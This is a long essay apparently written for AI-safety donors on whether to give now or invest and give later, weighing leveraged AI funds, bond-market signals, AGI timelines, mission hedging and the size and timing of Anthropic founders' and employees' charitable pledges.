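Borrowing made both the gain and the loss larger. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), an article on a German investment site, reports that the fund held about four dollars of shares for every dollar of capital. At that ratio, a 10% fall in share prices costs investors 40% of their money, and a 25% fall leaves them with nothing. *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained* (Buchwald, 2026) describes how the fund had to sell most of its public holdings to a rival, Citadel, at a steep discount when AI shares dropped in July 2026. The German site reports that the shares rose 20% or more on the day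 of the sale.

The same site gives a return of 193% for 2025. If that is right, $100 invested at the start of 2025 had grown to about $550 by the end of September 2026, even after the crash. But $100 invested at the end of June 2026 had fallen to $35 by then.

A large foundation couldn't have earned the early returns on most of its money. The fund started with about $225 million, which at the reported rates would have grown to about $3.6 billion by the end of June 2026. Its holdings peaked at around $45 billion, so most of that money was borrowed or came from investors who had missed some of the best months.

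Aschenbrenner has since told investors that he will accept volatility but will never again risk the fund's survival, according to Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says*. Donors need the same rule, because a donor who loses everything has nothing left to give, even if she was right about AI.

### Whether high returns can continue

The commenter who suggested returns of 50–100% a year to Dickens cited the record of AI funds, but also gave an argument that doesn't depend on it. Suppose AI, robotics, chips and their suppliers make up about 3% of all capital today and will make up nearly all of it after an intelligence explosion. An investor's share of these industries would then grow about thirtyfold in value over the next decade or so.

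Thirtyfold growth in ten years is about 40% a year, slightly below the bottom of the commenter's range, though he thought more targeted bets could do better. The 3% is also only an assumption. And present owners' wealth can grow much less than the industry does, because companies issue new shares to pay for data centres and factories. If two-thirds of the industry's eventual value belongs to people who invested later, today's owners get tenfold growth instead of thirtyfold. But an intelligence explosion would probably increase the total amount of capital, which would raise that figure.

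Dickens replied that donors who extrapolate from history should use the stock market's long-run return of about 5% after inflation. Donors who expect AI shares to do better need a reason why other investors haven't already noticed and bid up the price. A fund's excellent results over the last three to five years are not such a reason, because everyone can see them. Dickens added that shares with unusually high returns over three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards, and that successful mutual funds tend to fall back to average.

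This evidence comes from ordinary industries, so it can't rule out an exceptional one, and Dickens accepts that AI shares may be a good investment. But optimists need to show why AI would be an exception. Suppose AI shares will either rise tenfold in five years or halve. If their expected return is 5% a year, the chance of the tenfold rise is only about 8%. A donor who thinks the chance is 50% must believe that other investors have underestimated it by a factor of six. Investors demand some extra return for taking risks, which would raise the 8% a little, but it would still be far below 50%.

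### What interest rates suggest

MacAskill and Davidson believe that investors have underestimated AI, according to the summary of their conversation for Forethought. Real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, offer a way to check this. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them. Lenders would then demand more interest, so either belief should raise real rates. Great uncertainty about the future can have the opposite effect, because it makes people save more as a precaution.

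*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) uses a simple version of this theory in which one extra percentage point of expected yearly growth adds two points to the real interest rate. An extra percentage point in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, adds one point. If all investors accepted the earlier examples' 9.7% yearly chance of being too late, and thought money would be worthless to them afterwards, real rates would be about ten points higher, far above what American government bonds pay.

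Andrews and Farboodi looked at how these bonds moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. No single release, or group of two or three, accounted for the pattern.

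A fall in bond yields is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts for news that AGI is closer. Taken literally, the theory implies that the average AI release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations: the gains from AI may go mostly to wealthy households that save a lot and buy safe bonds, or AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

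The result also depends on which model releases are studied. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) builds on the same method but separates closed models, which companies keep to themselves, from open models, which anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi report that yields here fell after closed releases but rose after open ones. So the overall effect of AI progress on interest rates may be smaller than their own sample suggests.

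Bond investors evidently pay attention to AI, but the level of interest rates gives little sign that they expect AGI to make money useless within a few years. A donor who does expect this can treat the disagreement as an opportunity to profit or as a reason to doubt her own timelines. If she is confident that investors are wrong, she also has a reason to take out a ten-year loan and donate the money now, since repaying it will cost her little if money is useless by then. Investors' mistakes therefore don't always make waiting more attractive.

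### The risk of one company's shares

Many donors with AI wealth own shares in the company they work for rather than a broad fund. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. IBTimes UK reports that they reached $115.10 on their first day of trading and fell to $73.85 six days later. A planned gift of shares worth $1 million at the highest price would have been worth about $640,000 at the lowest. By 27 November the price had recovered to $91.88.

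Over longer periods, single shares are riskier than most people expect. The finance researcher Hendrik Bessembinder studied about 26,000 American shares traded since 1926 and found that most returned less than short-term government debt over their lifetimes. About 4% of companies produced the market's entire net gain. Anthropic may well be one of these exceptions, but its employees have an especially strong motive to believe that it is.

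Volatility lowers the typical result even when the average return is the same. Suppose a broad fund typically grows by 5% a year and its yearly returns have a standard deviation of 15%. A share with the same average return but a standard deviation of 30% typically grows by only about 1.6% a year, because a 50% loss takes a 100% gain to reverse. The share's average matches the fund's because it has a small chance of a huge gain. A donor who wants to pay salaries every year should usually prefer the fund.

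### How long there is to use the money

To use a forecast of AI timelines, a donor needs to know what event it refers to. Ord's median of 2038 is for transformative AI, which he defines in an interview with Wiblin (2026) as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has at least doubled the speed of scientific and technological progress. He chose this level because he regards it as the deadline for alignment. He couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months, a possibility he associates with Daniel Kokotajlo, but he thought this less likely.

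Other people forecast when AI will reach an earlier step, such as doing all AI research without people or passing a list of tests for "general" AI. These dates can even move in opposite directions. Andrews and Farboodi found that after some model releases, Metaculus forecasters expected AI to meet one definition of general AI later than they had before. On other questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, the same releases seem to have raised expectations of AI progress on average. A donor who wants to prevent a takeover should use a date like Ord's and allow for the chance that money becomes less useful before then.

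The break-even rule shows how much the date matters. Suppose a donor waits five years, and the chance that money stops being able to help is the same every year. The median date then determines the chance that her money can still help when she gives it. The last two columns of the table give the smallest g that makes waiting worthwhile, where g is the good done by a later dollar compared with a dollar now.

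| Median time left | Chance of being in time after five years | Yearly return needed if g is 1 | g needed at 5% a year | g needed if money grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 31% | 26% | 2.5 | 0.32 |
| 7 years | 61% | 10.4% | 1.3 | 0.16 |
| 12 years (Ord) | 75% | 5.9% | 1.05 | 0.13 |
| 15 years | 79% | 4.7% | 0.99 | 0.13 |

If a dollar spent later does as much good as a dollar spent now, waiting breaks even only if the money doubles by the median date. At 5% a year, doubling takes about 14 years, so a donor with a median of 15 years is close to indifferent before she considers whether research will become easier. With a median of three years, she should wait at that return only if research becomes 2.5 times as productive. In the earlier example, that would require about 62% of the work to become 37.5 times cheaper, compared with about a quarter when the chance of being in time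 was 60%.

Under these assumptions, the time research takes to produce results doesn't change the comparison. If a project takes two years, the chance that AGI arrives during those years reduces the value of a grant by the same proportion whether it is made now or in five years. The assumption that this chance is the same every year matters more. A donor who is sure that AGI won't arrive in the next three years loses only what early work would have added by waiting that long. In Dickens's decade model, donors save for this reason when AGI is very unlikely to arrive in the next ten years. But if the yearly chance is rising, delay reduces the value of slow projects more than the table suggests.

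### Which timelines to plan for

A donor who gives both short and long timelines a reasonable chance might do best to plan for the one in which her money achieves more. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a rough research note, compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. "Leverage" means the good a person can expect to do if a given date is right. To choose between plans, the donor multiplies each date's leverage by its probability.

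People often argue that short timelines offer more leverage because fewer people have prepared for them and the risk of a takeover is higher. In favor of longer timelines, Forethought argues that they give donors and researchers more time to build up money, people and knowledge, and that preventing a takeover does more good if the future that follows is likely to be good.

Two people at Forethought estimated this second effect by multiplying four probabilities: that no small group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe occurs, that people with good enough values have influence, and that they don't make major mistakes in working out or combining what they want. For the 2027, 2035 and 2045 dates, one got 21%, 27% and 14%, and the other got 4.4%, 6.8% and 4.3%. The risk of extreme concentration of power lowers the estimates for 2027, and the growing influence of authoritarian countries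 such as China lowers those for 2045.

Both people rank 2035 first, but their numbers differ by a factor of three to five. They also say they could easily have ranked 2027 first with a slightly different model or on another day. The calculation is better evidence that the value of the future should count than that 2035 is the best date.

If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, there will be too little time to train researchers or set up organisations, and tens of billions of dollars will have few good uses. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on short timelines, while funders should plan for automation closer to 2035.

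For example, suppose a donor thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, but her money could reduce the chance of a takeover three times as much if the date is 2035. With the first person's values, planning for 2027 scores 2 × 1 × 0.21 = 0.42, and planning for 2035 scores 1 × 3 × 0.27 = 0.81. She should plan for 2035, although she considers it less likely.

Forethought points out that some long-term work has to start early. Students need years to become researchers, an AI safety field in China would take a long time to build, and someone who wins a state office in 2028 may hold a national one by 2035. A donor who plans for 2035 therefore still has a reason to fund this kind of work now, and to save some money for AI workers later, which is close to what Ord recommended in 2014.

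The advice also becomes worse if every funder follows it. Projects that could help in the next two years would lose funding, and the first dollars spent on them would become unusually valuable. Ord told Wiblin that work aimed at short timelines has advantages because it is more concrete and more neglected, and covers the period when society is least prepared. He wants different people to specialise in different timelines. A small donor can choose one that the large funders have neglected.

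For efforts to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, Forethought favours focusing on timelines of ten years or more. Humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover on those timelines, so the improvements are more likely to matter. MacAskill's large donors mostly have this kind of work in mind, which is one reason they can wait.

### Whether money still matters after AGI

In the table, a donor's chance to help ends when AGI arrives. If money might still be useful afterwards, waiting becomes more attractive, especially for people with short timelines. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a dollar can still help after AGI. With a median timeline of three years, the chance that money can help in five years rises from 31% to 52%, and the required g at 5% a year falls from 2.5 to 1.5. With a median of 15 years, the chance rises only from 79% to 86%.

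In the discussion that ScienceMon started, Tristan Cook wrote that he expects money to be useless after AGI. He thought the most likely result was that people lose power or die out, and he suspected that most good outcomes would look nothing like the present. A superintelligent system might try to do what humanity would want after careful reflection. Cook wasn't sure how individual wealth would fit into this, since such a system might give weight to each person rather than to each dollar.

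Caleb Maresca's case for saving assumes that the economy and property rights survive. Maresca adds that a good outcome for people may not be good for animals, so donors could still have a great deal to do for animal welfare. But money saved for that purpose would not fund AI risk research.

Jackson Wagner thinks money will eventually stop mattering, but not as soon as AGI appears. Unless AI goes from human level to total control in hours or weeks, he expects a transition in which AI rapidly changes the economy and ordinary people can still influence the result. This is the only period after AGI that matters to a donor to AI risk research, because powerful AI already exists and there is still time to make it safe.

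Ord's remarks to Wiblin suggest that the transition could be long. He compares a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre to a brilliant graduate, who could get any entry-level job but couldn't run a large company without years of experience. He guesses that the system might need another six months to learn to do a senior job well in some fields, and 20 years in others. Governments, companies and charities might keep working in familiar ways for much of that time.

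But an AI system might become dangerous long before it can run a company well, for example by learning to break into computer systems or copy itself. A long economic transition therefore helps donors who want to influence how people share wealth and power more than it helps donors who want to prevent an AI takeover.

The length of the transition probably also depends on when it starts. Forethought expects a slower takeoff on longer timelines, partly because the kinds of progress that AI can speed up most quickly are likely to come first. A slow takeoff would give donors a long time to hire AI systems that can do research at a human level and are still under human control. If AI research is fully automated by 2027, that time would probably be short. A donor saving to buy AI labour is therefore relying mainly on a later, slower takeoff, even if she expects AI shares to pay for that labour in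 an earlier, faster one.

### When high returns come too late

Forethought also expects shares in today's leading AI companies to be most valuable if AGI arrives soon. If it takes longer, a slump in AI is more likely, and so is other companies overtaking the current leaders. A donor who holds these shares would therefore have the most money when there is the least time and the transition is shortest, and the least money when they could use it well.

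Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and AI shares rise tenfold if it is fast and halve if it is slow. If progress is slow, money given later will certainly still be in time to help, and each dollar will do as much good as it does today. If progress is fast, the money may come too late. Keeping the shares is then better than giving now if the chance of being in time in the fast case is above 15%, assuming a dollar that arrives in time does as much good as it does today. If so many other AI investors have become donors that such a dollar does only a fifth as much good, the chance has to be above 75%.

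Those figures assume a 50% chance of a tenfold rise. Suppose instead that the chance is 8%, which fits an average return of 5%, that money has a 10% chance of being in time in the fast future, and that other donors have no effect. A dollar kept in AI shares then does 0.54 times as much good as a dollar given now. A dollar in a broad fund that grows by 5% a year in both futures does 1.18 times as much, since most of its value comes from the future where there is time to spend it. So a donor who agrees with Dickens about the market may still want to wait, but with her money in a broad fund rather than AI shares.

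### When mission hedging makes sense

Mission hedging implies the opposite, that a donor who fears fast AI progress should own more AI shares. It is one form of a broader strategy that *When to diversify?* defines as investing to have more money when money is more valuable.

The usual example of mission hedging is climate change. If the world burns more oil than expected, oil companies do well and climate charities have more to do, so a donor to those charities might buy oil shares. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* works through a case in which an ordinary investor would put 10% of a portfolio into one oil company and a mission hedger would put in 19%.

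For AI, mission hedging depends on whether an extra dollar does more good when progress is fast. In the earlier example, a dollar did three times as much good in an AI boom as it did otherwise. If the dollar has less than a one-in-three chance of arriving in time, the index fund is better.

In *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, Dickens considers only whether donors should buy AI shares as a hedge, not whether the shares are a good investment in general. The answer depends on how the value of money changes with AI progress, how much the speed of progress varies, and how closely any investment follows it. If progress is steady, donors have little to hedge against. If share prices follow progress only loosely, a hedger takes on a lot of volatility and may still be short of money when AI advances quickly.

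Recent share prices give some support to both sides. AI shares fell sharply in October 2026, and NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) reports that investors had become worried about a slowdown in AI development after comments by Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A hedger would want AI shares to behave this way, losing value when the danger seems further away. But investors were also worried about corporate debt, the American elections and the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, which can lower the price of AI shares without making AI any safer.

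One commenter on the essay argued that donors might borrow more to buy AI shares as a hedge, since the hedge is only valuable if AI takes off. Situational Awareness shows the risk of borrowing to invest. Its investors could be right about where AI is heading and still lose most of their money, because a lender can demand repayment before the forecast comes true. Aschenbrenner later told them that being too early is the same as being wrong.

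*A generalized strategy of mission hedging* adds that a hedger should be sure she will still want to support her chosen cause, because the strategy ties her money to it. It names AI safety as one of the most promising uses of the strategy, because many of its donors are confident of its importance. Other people think the idea is wrong in itself. One person, replying to the remark that *the wealth of many donors to AI safety is pretty correlated* with AI stocks, compares these donors to climate donors who own oil companies, and mocks them for promising to sell and give the money away but never doing so while prices are rising. A donor can partly answer this second criticism by setting a sale date or price in advance.

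Mission hedging suits a donor whose money could do a lot of good in a short time if AI advances quickly. She might pay for computing to run urgent safety experiments, or support groups that already have staff and could respond to a crisis. Training and new organisations take longer to produce results, so a donor who funds them does the most good if AI advances slowly. She should hold fewer AI shares than an ordinary investor, or give the money now. Neither case justifies keeping almost everything in one company, as many employees of AI companies do. Even the hedger in the oil example put only 19% into a single company's shares.

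## How much other money is coming, and how much will be given

Many Anthropic employees keep nearly all their wealth in the company's shares, and about half of all its employees have promised to give some of their shares away. If that money reaches AI risk research soon, each dollar from other donors will do less good afterwards. Kaufman's plan to give early and Manifund's reply to MacAskill both depend on this. But the employees have promised the money to charity in general, and nobody knows how much of it will go to AI risk research or when.

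### What the field spends now

According to the AI safety funder bulletin, four large funders gave about $490 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.7 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's own figures suggest it provided roughly 70% of the 2025 total and will provide about 60% of the 2026 total, so the field still depends heavily on one organisation. These totals exclude smaller donors, governments and the safety teams inside AI companies.

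Much larger sums have been in the news, but they are mostly for other things. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to two programmes, one on curing diseases and one on "AI resilience". In March, Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* that the foundation would give $1 billion within a year, divided among life sciences, the effects of AI on jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. If AI resilience gets a quarter of this first billion, it will receive $250 million. If it eventually gets half of the $25 billion, spread over ten years, it will receive $1.25 billion a year, which is close to what the whole field spends today. But resilience also includes work to increase AI's benefits, so only some of this money would pay for research to prevent a catastrophe.

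Ten older foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, have committed $500 million over five years to an initiative called Humanity AI. Its priorities are democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). Most of these priorities concern how AI affects society now, so a donor worried about catastrophe should count little of the money as competition.

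### What Anthropic's founders and employees have promised

Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. It sold 956 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, in the largest listing in history, according to KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026).

Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that this pledge was worth $37.8 billion in early 2026, when Anthropic was worth $380 billion. At the offer price, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to an Associated Press article on KSL.

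Employees can also pledge shares to charity, which Anthropic matches three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. About half of the employees take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it owns. The fund may make large gifts to nonprofits or directly pay people who lose work because of AI, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*.

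UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that, at about $95 a share, the fund would be worth $80 billion, the employees' pledges $23 billion and the company's matching shares $53 billion. The table below gives the approximate numbers of shares implied by these figures and the founders' $112 billion, with their value at the lowest price since the listing, the offer price and the price on 4 December.

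| Who has promised the shares | Shares | At $73.85 | At $83 | At $126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders | 1.35 billion | $100 billion | $112 billion | $170 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 billion | $63 billion | $71 billion | $107 billion |
| Company matching | 0.55 billion | $41 billion | $46 billion | $69 billion |
| Employees | 0.24 billion | $18 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
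| Total | 3 billion | about $220 billion | about $250 billion | about $375 billion |

The total is about 18% of the company, close to the "roughly 20%" that Anthropic says it has set aside for the public good. The total may count some shares twice if founders have also used the matching programme.

At the offer price, the promises are worth nearly 150 times what the four funders expected to give in 2026, but they cover giving to every cause. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers, and at least one co-founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Still, TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and organisations connected with effective altruism.

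Leaving out the Public Benefit Fund, about $180 billion remains at the offer price. If the donors give a tenth of this to AI risk over ten years, the field gets an extra $1.8 billion a year, which roughly doubles its present budget. If they give 30% over five years, it gets an extra $10.8 billion a year, which brings its budget to more than seven times the present level. Both seem possible, and the best time for a donor to give is very different in the two cases.

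### Why the money may come late

Anthropic employees have already donated some of the money. In August 2026 they gave shares that the company matched with about 28 million of its own, worth $2 billion, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. The employees themselves must have given between $0.7 billion and $2 billion, depending on how many of them qualified for the more generous match. Their gifts and the match add up to more than the four funders expected to spend on AI safety all year.

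But donated shares can stay in a donor-advised fund for years. Anthropic works with companies that run such funds, including Daffy, so employees can get the match and the tax relief before choosing a charity. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year but sets no such minimum for donor-advised funds. Charities may therefore have received little from the August donations so far.

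Most of the remaining shares can't be sold or given away yet, and many employees must hold the bulk of theirs until spring 2027. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10% on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, they have to set the number of shares, the price and the date of any sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days.

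The largest release comes after the first-quarter 2027 results or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is sooner, so by mid-May. Up to 3 billion shares could then become available for sale, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. That is about three times as many as investors bought in the listing. According to the prospectus, such sales, or even the expectation of them, could lower the price. The shares may therefore lose value just when most employees can first donate them. Someone who donates in May 2027 may take until the end of the year to choose a grantee, and a training programme funded then might produce its first new researchers in 2028 or 2029.

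Employees may also prefer to wait. Transformer reported in early 2026 that buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell their shares, apparently because many staff thought the price was too low. MacAskill's reason for waiting also applies to employees who expect the price to triple.

People who kept their shares have done very well so far. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in March 2025, according to Protos, so the price had risen about fifteenfold by the listing. The four funders' giving grew about 3.5-fold between 2025 and 2026. If the good a dollar does falls in proportion to the field's budget, as in the logarithmic example, the shares could still do about four times as much good at the offer price as in March 2025. An employee who ignored Eth and Perez's advice to sell and donate may not regret it. But most of this gain is still unrealized, and people who buy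 the shares today can't earn it.

### Why some of it may never come

Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, examines the terms of the founders' pledge. No charity can sue a founder who breaks it. The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the listing, about 1.4% of their holdings, for nearly $2 billion, so they could start giving on a large scale now, but they don't have to.

Pledges made in shares also change in value every day. As Canelakes puts it, Anthropic's giving is "only as big as its share price". That price rose from its low of $73.85 to just over $121 on 3 December, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026). The rise added about $64 billion to the founders' pledge, nearly 40 times the whole field's yearly budget. It followed the return of Nvidia's chief executive, not a decision by anyone to give more.

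The Public Benefit Fund can also receive another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value passes a set threshold, starting at $124.50 a share. The shares reached $126 on 4 December, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*. Another 2% would be worth about $42 billion at the first threshold, but the board can decide not to transfer it.

The field has lost a major donor before. Sam Bankman-Fried owned more than half of the wealth in Cook's 2022 estimate, but his company, FTX, collapsed that November, and he later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Charities that had counted on grants promised by the FTX Future Fund never received the money, and some had to return earlier grants.

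Kaufman told Transformer that Anthropic donations wouldn't be clawed back even if the whole AI industry collapsed, because the employees earned their shares legitimately. Anthropic also sells a real product, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and an operating profit on its own adjusted measure. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. If demand for AI grows much more slowly than Anthropic expects, its shares could lose most of their value even without fraud.

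A charity that has received Anthropic money can therefore probably keep it, but it would be unwise to hire people on the basis of a pledge. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. This is harder for AI safety groups while one funder provides more than half of the money. Having several donors also helps less if they all own AI shares, because a fall in their price would make all the donors poorer at once.

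### Whether people keep such promises

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though this is his impression rather than a count of kept and broken pledges. He expects AI donors to act with more urgency because they see extreme danger and great promise in the technology.

Transformer gives a similar history. Bill Hewlett and Bill Gates set up huge foundations, while Steve Jobs reportedly never took part in public philanthropy. Billionaires rarely turned to charity until long after their companies went public, often in retirement. Dustin Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg were exceptions, and started giving around the time Facebook went public.

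Donors who start early can still give slowly. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna launched Good Ventures in 2011, and eight years later it was giving away only about 2% of its potential assets a year. If Anthropic's founders gave 2% of their $112 billion each year, they would give about $2.2 billion a year across all causes. If a fifth of that went to AI risk, it would add about $450 million a year, or roughly a quarter of the field's present budget. The founders could eventually keep their pledge and still provide little before AGI arrives.

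Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, thinks people who work in AI will give sooner because they can already see its effects. His company makes money from people who open giving accounts, so he has a financial reason to think this. The August donations are some evidence for his view, but the promise of up to three extra shares for each one donated would make many people hurry.

Even if a donor's money is available in time, her values may have drifted by then and she may give it to something else. Manifund (2025) lists value drift as one reason for an Anthropic employee to donate early, arguing that someone in 2025 shouldn't simply defer to the person they will be in 2028. Drift can be an improvement if the later person has better reasons. But a donor who thinks that new wealth and new friends may distract her can count drift as a yearly loss, like the chance of being too late.

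Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that a donor loses interest in AI risk, and a 9.7% chance that money stops being able to help. After five years, the chance that her money still goes to AI risk research and arrives in time is 46%, compared with 60% if she were certain to stay interested. If later dollars do as much good as present ones, she needs a yearly return of about 16.6% to justify waiting, compared with 10.8% if her interest were certain to last.

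### Ways to bind oneself

A donor-advised fund solves only part of this problem, because the donor can still switch to another cause or delay the decision indefinitely.

An irrevocable gift to an independent foundation commits her more firmly, especially if the foundation's constitution names AI risk and requires it to spend the money by a certain date. Moskovitz and Tuna did something similar in 2025, when they moved their early stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, according to KSL. That transfer determines who benefits from the shares, but it doesn't determine when a charity will receive any money from them.

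Employees have a strong financial reason to commit their shares to charity. Suppose a long-serving employee has $1 of shares. If she donates them, Anthropic adds $3 and charities receive $4. If she sells them, pays 30% in tax and gives the rest to a political group, the group receives $0.70. Political work would have to do 5.7 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. For a newer employee, whose donations Anthropic matches one to one, the figure is 2.9. Eth and Perez may well be right that some political work is worth giving up tax relief for, but losing the match as well makes it much more expensive to fund.

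The Public Benefit Fund's shares may not support political contributions or lobbying at any level. Anthropic gives to policy advocacy as a company, including a contribution to Public First Action, but it chooses groups whose aims it shares. Most of the new money therefore can't be used for political work. A donor who wants to fund that work faces less competition than she would expect from the totals, as long as she keeps her own money outside a donor-advised fund.

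Anthropic employees might pledge shares to charity partly to gain influence over the company. thezvi describes a special class of Anthropic shares that gives employees votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged. The size of the pledges therefore doesn't show how quickly employees want to give.

Manifund proposed a way for Anthropic employees to fund charities before they could sell their shares. In its example, an employee, Alice, donates $25,000 of shares, and Anthropic's match brings this to $100,000. Another donor, Dave, has $100,000 in cash set aside for charity and wants to own Anthropic shares. They swap inside an account that Manifund manages. Alice can then give $100,000 to MATS immediately, and Dave holds the shares until he can sell them and donate the proceeds. Manifund imagined the shares being worth $500,000 in 2028. Given how much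 the price actually rose after March 2025, they would have been worth about $1.5 million at the listing. Anthropic showed little interest in the scheme, and Manifund noted in April 2025 that the company was arranging something different with donor-advised funds.

The swap brings money forward only if Dave would otherwise have kept his cash. If he was going to donate $100,000 that year anyway, charities receive the same amount that year as they would have without the swap, and all that changes is which donor chooses the recipients now and which chooses later. To increase the field's budget before the shares can be sold, Alice needs to swap with someone like the patient donors who put their savings in index funds.

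### Whether the field can use the money

Pledged money reduces the value of another donor's dollar only when someone spends it on the same work. The number of grantmakers limits how soon that can happen. Hazell estimates that there are 30 to 60 grantmakers, and Muehlhauser expects a new one to move $30 million a year. If each of them moved that much, they would give away $0.9–1.8 billion a year, about what the large funders expected to give in 2026. At the same rate, spending an extra $10 billion a year would take more than 300 new grantmakers.

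Grantmakers could make larger grants instead, but grantees would still need people to do the research. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year including overheads, $10 billion would employ about 33,000 people for a year. Abramovitch estimated that 1,400 people now work on AI safety. Some of the money could go to computing, particularly if AI agents do more of the research, but the field can't hire 20 times as many capable people in a year or two.

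The field's spending can still grow quickly. Coefficient Giving was on track to nearly triple its yearly commitments in 2026. If the whole field doubled its spending every year, it would go from $1.7 billion to $11.7 billion in a little under three years. At Coefficient Giving's recent pace, it would get there in less than two. But nobody knows whether the last few billion dollars would fund anything useful.

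Charities in other fields have found that growth takes preparation even when the work is simple. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households by phone, which ought to be one of the easiest ways to spend a large sum. It has spent months looking for obstacles to growth, and one is that some recipients need a phone, which costs about $15. This year it raised money to build a supply chain for phones. Its president told the Associated Press that he felt "cautious optimism" but couldn't foresee what would happen. An AI safety group that needs experienced managers probably has to start preparing even earlier.

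Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, thinks that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Several advisers are ready to help new donors. Coefficient Giving now runs funds that outsiders can join and is seeking donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Transformer also lists Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project. Such advisers could move money faster than thousands of employees each searching for charities alone. But if most employees use the same few advisers, work that these advisers don't favour will remain underfunded.

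Some of the groups that could best use donations from Anthropic's employees may have a reason to refuse them. Anthropic's safety policy recommends that independent bodies review companies' claims about safety, and says that these bodies must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who now works there and led the revision of the policy, has pointed out that its employees could be "a major source of donations" for the groups that might do these reviews. Transformer names METR as one possible reviewer. A group that judges Anthropic's models while depending on donations from its staff would have trouble convincing outsiders that its judgements were honest, even if they were. A donor without AI shares may therefore be especially useful to such groups after the employees' money arrives. Such a donor may also be especially useful to PauseAI and MIRI, which can expect little from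 people whose wealth depends on AI.

### How this changes the case for giving first

In this example, a small donor can give now or in two years. The field spends $1.7 billion this year, and the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the field's budget. The donor's money earns 5% a year, but each year there is a 9.7% chance that the money stops being able to help. The table compares three possible levels of giving by other donors in two years.

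| Other donors' giving in two years | Good done by waiting, compared with giving now | Growth needed for waiting to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Large and soon: $11.7 billion a year | 13% | 8.4 times |
| Small: $1.9 billion a year | 80% | 1.4 times |
| Late: still $1.7 billion a year | 90% | 1.2 times |

If a lot of other money arrives soon, almost nothing can justify waiting. Research would have to become more than seven times as productive in two years to make up for the crowding caused by that money. An Anthropic shareholder who waited for the share price to grow instead would need the company to be worth more than $12 trillion.

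If the increase is small, the decision depends much more on whether research gets easier. Waiting is better if a dollar of research does 24% more good in two years than it does now, which a donor could reasonably expect for work that AI agents can help with. If the money comes late, an 11% improvement is enough. The donor would then have several years to look for better evidence, but she should still plan to give before the others do.

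A donor who considers all three cases equally likely would do about 61% as much good by waiting as by giving now. For waiting to be better, research would have to become about 1.6 times as productive in two years. This average depends heavily on the first case, so a donor who doubts that Anthropic's founders and employees will give quickly has much less reason to hurry. The delays in selling shares, the slow giving of earlier billionaires and the shortage of grantmakers are all reasons for doubt.

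The best early grants would be useful whether or not more money comes. A programme that trains grantmakers would help the field spend $10 billion well, and if the field stays small, its graduates can still examine proposals that nobody has time to read today. A new headquarters for an organisation that expects to grow tenfold is a much worse choice, because its value depends on that growth.

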